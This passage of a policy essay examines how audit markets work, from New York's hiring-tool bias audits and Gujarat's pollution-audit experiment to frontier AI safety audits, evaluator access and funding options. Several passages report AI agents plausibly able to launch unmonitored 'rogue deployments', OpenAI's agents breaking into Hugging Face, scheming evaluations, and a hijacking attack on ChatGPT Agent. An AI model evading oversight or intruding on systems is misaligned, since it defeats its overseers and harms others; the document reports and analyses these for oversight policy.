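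*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found more audits, but the market was still weak. The paper collected 44 reports, containing 116 audits, that employers and software vendors had published by November 2024. It identified 11 auditing firms, which averaged about four published reports each over 16 months. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that the law had failed to create a robust auditing market.

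Many of the audits also contained little useful information. Some used invented applicants, including one set whose scores came from a random number generator. In 83% of audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. One auditing firm declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants lacked this information, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. Employers also choose and pay their auditors. The same arrangement encouraged false reports in pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

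### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law, although job applicants had little chance of knowing whether a tool was covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

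The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became its commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over hidden fees, subscriptions and wages, but none under Local Law 144.

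Hiring tools may now get more attention from regulators. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies have adopted a joint policy statement on enforcing the law against AI. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reported that the department had more money and staff, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Both suggest a tougher approach, but it is not yet clear whether it has led to more audits.

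### Would guaranteed demand have helped?

Guaranteed demand would have been most useful for Common Criteria, where the cost of a certificate discourages small companies from seeking one. A minimum price for laboratory work would raise that cost further. The government could instead promise to buy a start-up's product if it passed. An order of $1.25m would cover the cost of the certificate in the earlier example, and it would cost taxpayers little extra if an agency needed the product anyway. If no agency did, a $250,000 grant towards the evaluation would be much cheaper.

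Governments should try to make evaluations cheaper before offering either kind of support. Sun and colleagues note that evaluating a product against an existing Protection Profile costs less because it needs less new documentation. Once a government has paid for a profile, every company with a similar product can use it, whereas a grant for a single evaluation helps only one company. Recognising certificates for longer would also spread their cost over more sales, but this would be risky for software that changes every month.

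A promise to buy more security assessments would have done little for FedRAMP before 2025, because it had nearly 90 services waiting and was approving only about 50 a year. If a guarantee had produced 30 more assessments a year, assessors would have had more work, but the queue would have grown by 30 services a year. The government needed more reviewers, a faster review or a way to pay agencies for sponsoring services that other agencies would use. In the example with five agencies, each could contribute $40,000 towards the sponsor's costs and still gain $40,000.

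In New York, subsidised audits would probably have produced more meaningless certificates. An employer that has already paid for an audit and hidden the result wouldn't publish it even if the audit were free. Suppose publishing a bad result would raise its chance of losing a $5m lawsuit by ten percentage points, an expected cost of $500,000. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city catches one offender in 17, roughly its record in the comptroller's review, the expected fine is only about $32,000.

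The threat of a lawsuit may also have grown. In December 2025 New York State amended its discrimination law to state expressly that a practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that this makes it riskier to keep using a tool after an audit has found a disparity. It also makes using an unaudited tool riskier, so some employers may commission more audits but publish fewer of them. An AI developer could similarly hesitate to publish a safety audit that found serious faults.

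Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all together. The city could also define covered tools by what they do rather than by how much weight employers say they give them. Employers would then find it harder to avoid an audit or hide bad results. If some small employers still couldn't afford to comply, the city could reasonably subsidise their audits, except any that relied on invented applicants.

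## Pollution audits in Gujarat paid at a fixed fee

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, much as New York employers do with bias audits. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a team of economists run an experiment in which about half the factories no longer did either. The team also measured pollution independently to check the audits' accuracy. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that auditors became far more honest when they were randomly assigned, spot-checked and paid a higher fixed fee.

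### Audits for less than they cost

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996. Highly polluting plants had to hire an approved auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Plants risked closure if they filed no report, and auditors could lose their licence for filing a false one. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

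The fees suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people in the industry said a report could be bought for 10,000. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Auditors had a conflict of interest because their income depended on pleasing the plants they checked. An auditor who agreed on the result beforehand could also skip the sampling and charge less than an honest competitor.

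Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent independent teams to repeat the measurements at plants still under the old system. For particles in chimney gases, auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% above it. The independent teams found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had been controlling their pollution to stay barely within the limit, both sets of readings would have clustered just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

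In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), the same team compared 17 audit firms and found that some were roughly accurate and others much less so. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms also faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to reassure the regulator. Reputation therefore had some value, but not enough to make the average audit reliable.

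### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the first group an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't refuse the auditor. They paid the auditor from a central pool, so the plant couldn't withhold the fee if it disliked the report.

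The fixed fee was 45,000 rupees, almost twice the average market fee and 12.5% more than the estimated cost of auditing a textile plant. More auditors wanted the work than the researchers needed.

Staff from engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the first year, the auditors knew about the rechecks, but the results didn't affect their pay.

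In the second year it did. The researchers scored each pollutant as follows and averaged the scores for each auditor:

Score = (auditor's reading − recheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of recheck readings

For one measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams a litre. An auditor who reported 29, just under the limit of 30, at a plant where the recheck found 130 would score about −0.5, which is the difference between the two readings divided by the standard deviation. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

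### Effects on reports and pollution

The table shows the main results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Outcome | Old system | Change under new system | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | −23.4 points | −31.0 to −15.8 |
| Auditor's reading minus recheck | −0.30 SD | +0.21 SD | +0.07 to +0.35 |
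| Actual pollution, all pollutants | 0.08 SD | −0.21 SD | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Actual water pollution | 0.11 SD | −0.30 SD | −0.61 to +0.01 |
| Actual air pollution | 0.02 SD | −0.05 SD | −0.16 to +0.06 |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57.3% | +2.7 points | −2.6 to +8.0 |

The new system eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

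The effect on pollution is less certain, partly because the estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the control group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the high readings were real. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants, but the evidence for a fall in air pollution alone is weak.

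The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from a true report. The regulator issued a closure warning or had the plant's utilities disconnected in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. This pattern of enforcement also explains why the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but stress that these figures rely on strong assumptions.

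### How much was due to the fee?

The experiment can't show the effect of the fixed fee alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment, central payment and rechecks. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

Their cost figures suggest that a higher fee alone would have achieved little. The new fee of 45,000 rupees was 21,000 above the old average, but the travel, sampling and laboratory work that many auditors had been skipping cost about 26,000. With only a price floor at the new fee, an auditor who kept inventing readings would have gained 21,000 per audit, while one who started doing the work would have been about 5,000 worse off than before. A plant could also have demanded part of the higher fee back in return for hiring the auditor.

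The fixed fee was probably still necessary. At a price of 24,000 rupees, an auditor would have lost about 16,000 on an honest audit of a textile plant, and rechecks might just have driven auditors out of business. An auction based only on price would have had the same problem, because an auditor who skips the sampling can always bid less.

Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, before they could earn a bonus for accuracy. When the bonus began in the second year, their readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.44). This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so the result assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. The largest possible difference in pay was also only 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 an auditor saved by skipping the work, so auditors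 probably also worried about losing their licences or future assignments.

Rechecks alone may have made reports more accurate. Late in the experiment, audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too. Extra income alone doesn't explain the results, since it would have improved the same firms' work under both systems.

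The experiment also doesn't show who would pay for such a scheme. The researchers raised the money for the study, but *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which cites the experiment in arguing that AI developers shouldn't choose or pay their auditors, describes the pool as government-distributed money. About 70% of plants filed reports under each system, so the new one didn't increase the number of audits. Two years may also have been too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who rechecked their work.

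### Gujarat's scheme after the experiment

In 2015 Gujarat extended parts of the new system across the state. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. The researchers' report to their American funder, reproduced by Grantome, says Gujarat also began paying auditors centrally. None of these accounts mentions an accuracy bonus.

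India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found serious weaknesses. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Some of their pollution readings didn't match those from the regulator's inspections or from sensors at the plants. The mismatches don't prove fraud, because pollution varies from day to day. The regulator also failed to question auditors about missing data and kept the reports from the public.

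The regulator had little capacity to follow up. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of operating permits it had granted under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, while the number of samples it analysed each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. Annual samples per permit fell from about two to less than one. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts. No one appears to have tested the statewide scheme against a control group, so it is unclear how much of the experiment's benefit survived.

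The state of Odisha went further on payment. *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017), a circular from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board, has the regulator pick auditors at random and pay them at a rate it sets. Plants pay the regulator 15,000 or 25,000 rupees a year, depending on their size, and avoid routine inspections in return. Auditors who file false reports risk blacklisting, but the circular doesn't provide for regular rechecks. Unless Odisha does them anyway, auditors still have a reason to skip work, even though plants no longer control them.

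India is now planning a national system. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment but leave audit fees to later guidelines. The government chose the National Productivity Council, a public body, to certify and monitor auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. In late May 2026 the council was still preparing to accept auditors' applications.

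### Would it work for AI safety audits?

Rechecks were useful in Gujarat because a second team could cheaply measure the same thing. Automated tests in an AI safety audit are even easier to repeat if the developer keeps an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's pollution may have changed by the time anyone returns. Other parts of an audit depend on judgement, such as whether a company's security would stop a determined attacker. Two careful auditors could disagree about that, and an accuracy bonus would encourage the first to guess what the second will think.

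The cost of rechecks depends on how much of the audit they repeat. In the invented market with a fee of £120,000, repeating one audit in five in full would add £24,000 to the average cost of an audit. Rerunning only the automated tests for one audit in five would add £2,000 if each rerun cost £10,000.

A single fee suited Gujarat because most of the plants were textile factories of broadly similar size. AI systems vary much more, as does the depth of their audits. If a simple audit costs £60,000 and a difficult one £300,000, a flat fee of £120,000 overpays for the first and gives the auditor doing the second a strong reason to do less work than it needs. A public body would need to set different fees for different levels of assurance and estimate the cost of careful work instead of copying the market price.

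Ranking auditors by accuracy also takes a large number of audits. With about 160 plants filing each year and three visits to each, a one-in-five chance of a recheck means roughly 100 rechecks a year. If leading AI developers had ten audits a year between them, the same rate would produce two rechecks, which is too few. Hiring tools and other common AI products are a closer match to Gujarat's factories.

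Random assignment also needs enough independent auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding every expert with ties to a developer could leave too few. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to auditors whom the developer didn't select. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments may need to last longer than a year where auditors take time to learn a client's business, as they probably would with a large AI developer. But longer assignments would also give auditors more time to become friendly with the developer.

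A client can influence even a randomly chosen auditor by helping decide what to examine. Gujarat's rules specified the report's format and the pollutants to measure. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. A central pool would need to pay for audits against a standard that the developer didn't write.

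The regulator's power to punish polluters is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI safety audits. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. AI safety audits are still largely voluntary, so a developer can refuse an auditor it didn't choose, or stop having audits. A public pool might then pay for accurate reports on the developers with the least to hide. A government would have more influence over developers that want to sell to it, and could require an audit by an assigned auditor before buying from them.

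## The demand for AI safety audits and proposals to raise it

Businesses in many industries pay for help checking the AI they use or sell, and Britain alone has hundreds of suppliers. Deep audits of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models, are a separate and much smaller market. The developers decide whether to give an auditor access. The best-known auditor, a non-profit called METR, takes no money from them, so a guaranteed price would make little difference to it.

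### Britain's market for AI assurance

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in Britain. They employed about 12,600 people and generated £1.01bn of gross value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters of AI.

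The specialists accounted for about £360m of the total. DSIT doesn't give a separate figure for independent audits, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Much of the rest is advice, training and software.

The specialists sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceutical companies, which are used to managing risk. Most buyers want to protect their reputations. Foreign laws also bring in business, since British customers increasingly seek assurance with the EU's AI Act and New York's bias audit law in mind.

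Many other firms don't know what they need. In a DSIT-commissioned survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with British rules. Nearly all had heard of compliance audits, but only 35% knew about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

DSIT estimates that customers could be spending £1.08bn to £5.05bn more than they do. This wide range covers what firms might buy if they understood the risks, not orders that suppliers can't fill. At its recent growth rate of about 18% a year, the market would reach £6.53bn by 2035. A year after that estimate, the government said the market could reach £18.8bn, growing about 30% a year, if Britain removes the barriers to using AI. It isn't obvious that a market already growing by 18% a year needs a guaranteed price.

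### Professional standards and an £11m fund

The government's 2025 roadmap named four barriers to independent assurance. Customers can't judge the quality of what they buy. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand both AI and the law, and their clients often refuse to share information about their systems. Firms also have weak incentives to invest in new testing methods.

The list of barriers did not include a shortage of customers, although DSIT had blamed weak demand the year before. Guaranteed orders would do little about the first three barriers. They could make the quality problem worse, because a firm with a guaranteed income has less reason to prove that its audits are good.

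To raise quality, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting firms. It chose to start with the professionals. Certifying methods would be slow and expensive, as Common Criteria had shown, and could entrench bad methods while the field was still changing. Accrediting firms requires technical standards, and few exist yet.

In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on the new profession. BCS had already called for a register of practitioners. The consortium's first tasks include a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). A recognised qualification could provide part of the quality standard that a guarantee of audit fees would need, although none of this work gives auditors customers.

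The roadmap also promised £11m for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of testing highly capable systems. An earlier competition had given four teams just over £500,000 to work on bias audits.

It is unclear how much of the £11m innovation fund is open to assurance firms. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement science. The government awarded NPL the contract without a competition. It is worth £10.5m before VAT over four years, according to DSIT's notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £500,000 is left for everyone else.

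Other official statements suggest that the fund and the centre are funded separately. In March, Narayan listed them as two different measures in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described an £11m programme for research, pilot projects and prototypes. The government doesn't appear to have said outright whether they are separate. Either way, the money pays for better tools and methods, and assurance firms still have to find their own customers.

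### What a frontier audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. It acknowledges that its cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its ordinary interface, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
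| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Some of the model's inner workings, safety records, staff interviews | $1m or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to cheat |

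The levels matter because an accurate audit can still give a misleading picture of a company. An auditor might test a developer's main chatbot for three weeks and find nothing wrong, while the developer's own staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It judged that nobody could yet carry out audits at the top two levels, and suggested that both might be possible in 2027 if enough investment began soon. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess frontier developers and so stand to benefit from more of this work.

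At $1.33 to the pound, even an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly two to four times the £120,000 fee in the invented market. A frontier developer can easily afford that. Renting 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2.40 per chip an hour costs $240,000 an hour, so a $1m audit costs about as much as renting them for four hours. The fee probably deters developers less than the demands on their staff and the risk that an auditor leaks their secrets or publishes something embarrassing.

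### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In spring 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. An auditor with access only to public products could not have reached that conclusion.

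That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in outside evaluators and give them access much like an employee's.

Anthropic let in six staff from the AI evaluator METR on 15 October. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

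Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training,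 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Under its published terms, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and produce two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

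The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

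These agreements are mixed when measured against the four levels. METR's access at Anthropic is close to AAL-3 in some respects, but METR can't see everything, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks must accept their examiners.

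### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, and it earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses payment from AI companies and donations from people who work at frontier developers. But it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research. If a developer withdrew this free use, METR would have to pay for the models or publish less work.

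According to Clubic, Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. That rules out the usual auditing arrangement, in which the client pays most of the bill. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that developers stop paying directly for audits at AAL-3, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Auditors of frontier developers would struggle to stay independent even if they charged ordinary fees, because they have so few possible clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. An auditor that worked only for those six and charged them equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each.

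If the government bought a third of the auditor's work, each developer's share would fall to 11%, and the auditor could more easily afford to lose one developer's business. But the auditor would then depend heavily on the government, so it might go easy on systems that ministers wanted to buy.

Taxpayers already fund some testing directly. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless, but it then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time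 and could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was using.

A developer that gets safety tests from a government institute has less reason to pay a private firm for the same tests. A government that ran such an institute and also guaranteed private audit fees would need to avoid paying for the same work twice.

### What is in short supply

Limited access is a much bigger obstacle to frontier audits than developers' unwillingness to pay, which is probably the smallest. Most outside evaluators still see only what ordinary customers see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and developers decide who gets more access.

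Trained staff are also scarce. METR lists about two dozen technical staff. If all six signatories of the White House agreement wanted a six-person team like the one at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, about one and a half times METR's technical staff. Even six people per team may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that a team that size will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. His point about team size is hard to dispute, although security firms like his may hope to get such work.

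*Frontier AI Auditing* would bar experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but would let them help if they declare their interest. It also suggests training university researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and could benefit from the extra income.

A purchase guarantee could be most useful for hiring auditors. An auditing firm that takes a year to train someone can't sensibly hire for a four-month contract. A promise of three years' work would let it hire earlier, provided developers had also agreed to give the auditors access. Donations can also fund early hiring, but donors can change their minds, and few commit money for as long as an auditor's career.

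The companies still have little obligation to accept audits. They began admitting outside assessors in 2026, after a serious security incident and under political pressure, and they could stop when the pressure eases. OpenAI presents its new programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House agreement, but a promise to accept independent assessment leaves the company a lot of freedom over the scope, timing and choice of assessor.

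In the general market, by contrast, thousands of British businesses could already hire an auditor, but many don't because they see no need or can't tell which auditors are competent. Some smaller firms may find the price too high, but the survey evidence suggests that confusion about the rules is a bigger obstacle. Clarifying the rules would cost the government less than guaranteeing fees.

### Prizes, milestones and advance commitments

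In 2024 the researchers Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways urged the British government to put £50m into prizes, milestone payments and advance market commitments for AI assurance, more than four times the size of the fund the government later announced. Their proposal is one of the closest so far to a purchase guarantee.

The three kinds of payment would have different effects. Suppose the government has £10m to spend on a secure computing system that lets an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it. (Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have tested such a system, but only on small models.) A prize would pay £10m to the first team with a working version. Milestone payments might give a team £2m for a prototype, £3m for a successful trial and £5m for the finished product. An advance commitment might pay £100,000 for each of the first 100 audits that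 use the system.

Only the advance commitment gives the winner a reason to get its product used, but the winner also bears the risk that developers won't cooperate. If it expects only 40 audits, the promise is worth £4m to it, and it won't spend £6m on the product. The government could raise the payment to £150,000 or more per audit, but it would do better to get developers to agree to the audits first.

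Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that paying for results instead of funding research in advance makes sense when the funder knows what it wants but not who is most likely to achieve it, and can easily check a solution. Delaney's most promising example is hardware that limits or verifies what a data centre is doing. A funder could commit to buying a set number of devices that let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones, or offer a prize for a working prototype that meets targets for cost and quality.

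This would be a purchase guarantee for a component of trusted computing, a device that engineers can specify in detail. Delaney is much less hopeful about a prize for making AI systems reliably do what people want, because nobody can yet describe what a solution would look like.

Prizes also have drawbacks. Teams will aim for whatever the rules reward, even if it isn't what the funder needs. They have less reason to share early results, so several teams may spend money making the same mistakes. Small firms may not be able to afford years of work in the hope of a prize. Delaney suggests smaller awards along the way for teams that publish what they have learned, and some funding in advance.

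Delaney also argues that funders who expect high returns on their investments should prefer to pay later. If a funder can double its money in a year, it can offer a £2m prize next year for the cost of a £1m grant today. A reader objected that this helps only if the funder expects better returns than the researchers do. A researcher who could also double £1m in a year would value the grant as much as a guaranteed prize, and would prefer the grant if there were a chance of losing. The objection seems right, though many small research groups have no such investments and need the money for salaries.

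Prizes are a poor fit for audits because the main way to check an audit is to repeat much of it. Individual faults are easier to check. Once CAISI had shown its attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI could confirm that it worked. A government could pay, say, £100,000 for each serious fault that an outsider finds and a second team confirms. Software companies already run similar "bug bounty" programmes. But a tester who spent three months on a system with no serious faults would earn nothing, so testers would look for easy targets, and nobody would be paid for establishing that a system is safe.

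### Mandates and purchasing rules

Legally requiring audits would create demand without public money, including from developers that see no advantage in volunteering. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses a requirement for companies or systems above some threshold, with deeper audits for the most advanced. One difficulty is choosing a standard to audit against. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents, so an auditor could certify that a company had fully complied with a weak policy.

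A law could also require audits sooner than auditors can do them. If it required 50 AAL-2 audits next year and qualified auditors could do only 15, the other 35 would go undone or be done by unqualified people. The government could phase in the requirement over several years and pay auditors to train staff in the meantime. New York's experience with hiring tools suggests that the government would also have to check that companies comply.

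Purchasing rules are easier to introduce than a legal duty to be audited, because a government can decide for itself what it buys. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends requiring audits before public bodies buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. But a developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore this rule, and only a legal duty would bind it. The paper gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has put little priority on selling products to anyone.

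### Insurance and liability

Insurers could create demand for audits by offering discounts to a developer's customers. Suppose 1,000 businesses each pay £100,000 a year to insure against mistakes by the AI they use, and insurers take 10% off if an independent auditor has examined the underlying model. Together, the businesses would save £10m a year by choosing an audited model. A developer would probably pay for a £750,000 audit to keep those customers.

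For this to happen, businesses need to know whether their insurance covers AI. Many policies were written before the question came up. Some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI, while others sell special cover for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments rule quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. The paper acknowledges that insurance suits everyday failures better than the risks of developing a new frontier model, for which insurers have no record of past losses.

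Liability gives a developer a direct incentive to reduce risk, but the developer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10bn has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of damage. The expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer's own expected loss is $100m. An audit that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $100m a year to the public and $10m a year to the developer.

A $1m audit would still be a bargain for that developer. If it doesn't buy one, it probably doubts that the audit would reduce the risk or that a court would make it pay. Court cases could convince it that it would have to pay. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. A large award against a developer would probably raise demand for audits more than any subsidy would.

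Auditors face lawsuits too. A firm that earns $1m from an audit could be sued for far more if a developer's share price falls after a bad report, so it might avoid the riskiest companies, which most need an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as victims can still sue someone. It also warns against protecting developers from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, because this would let them buy legal immunity.

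### A levy or a state auditor

A levy on developers would raise money for audits without letting any company choose or pay its own auditor. Stopping companies from doing so was an important part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more honestly. At $1m per audit, two AAL-2 audits a year for each of the six signatories would cost about $12m annually. A public body could collect this from the companies in proportion to their spending on computing, and assign the auditors.

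Another advantage of the levy over a taxpayer-funded purchase guarantee is that a developer that has already paid its share saves no money by refusing the audit. It might still refuse in order to protect its secrets, so the public body would need a legal right to enter. The levy would also have to include small developers without driving them out of the market. A charge based on computing use would help, because a company that trains only small models would pay very little.

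The state could instead do the audits itself. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that public employees can find faults that a developer has missed. A government institute also does not need to please the companies it examines to win their business, and it may be able to use secret intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues against relying mainly on the state for audits. It says that governments struggle to pay enough to keep AI specialists, and that a government that both regulated and audited developers would hold a lot of power over the technology. It argues instead for private auditors under public supervision, with an official body that sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their licences. American financial auditors have worked under a similar body since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

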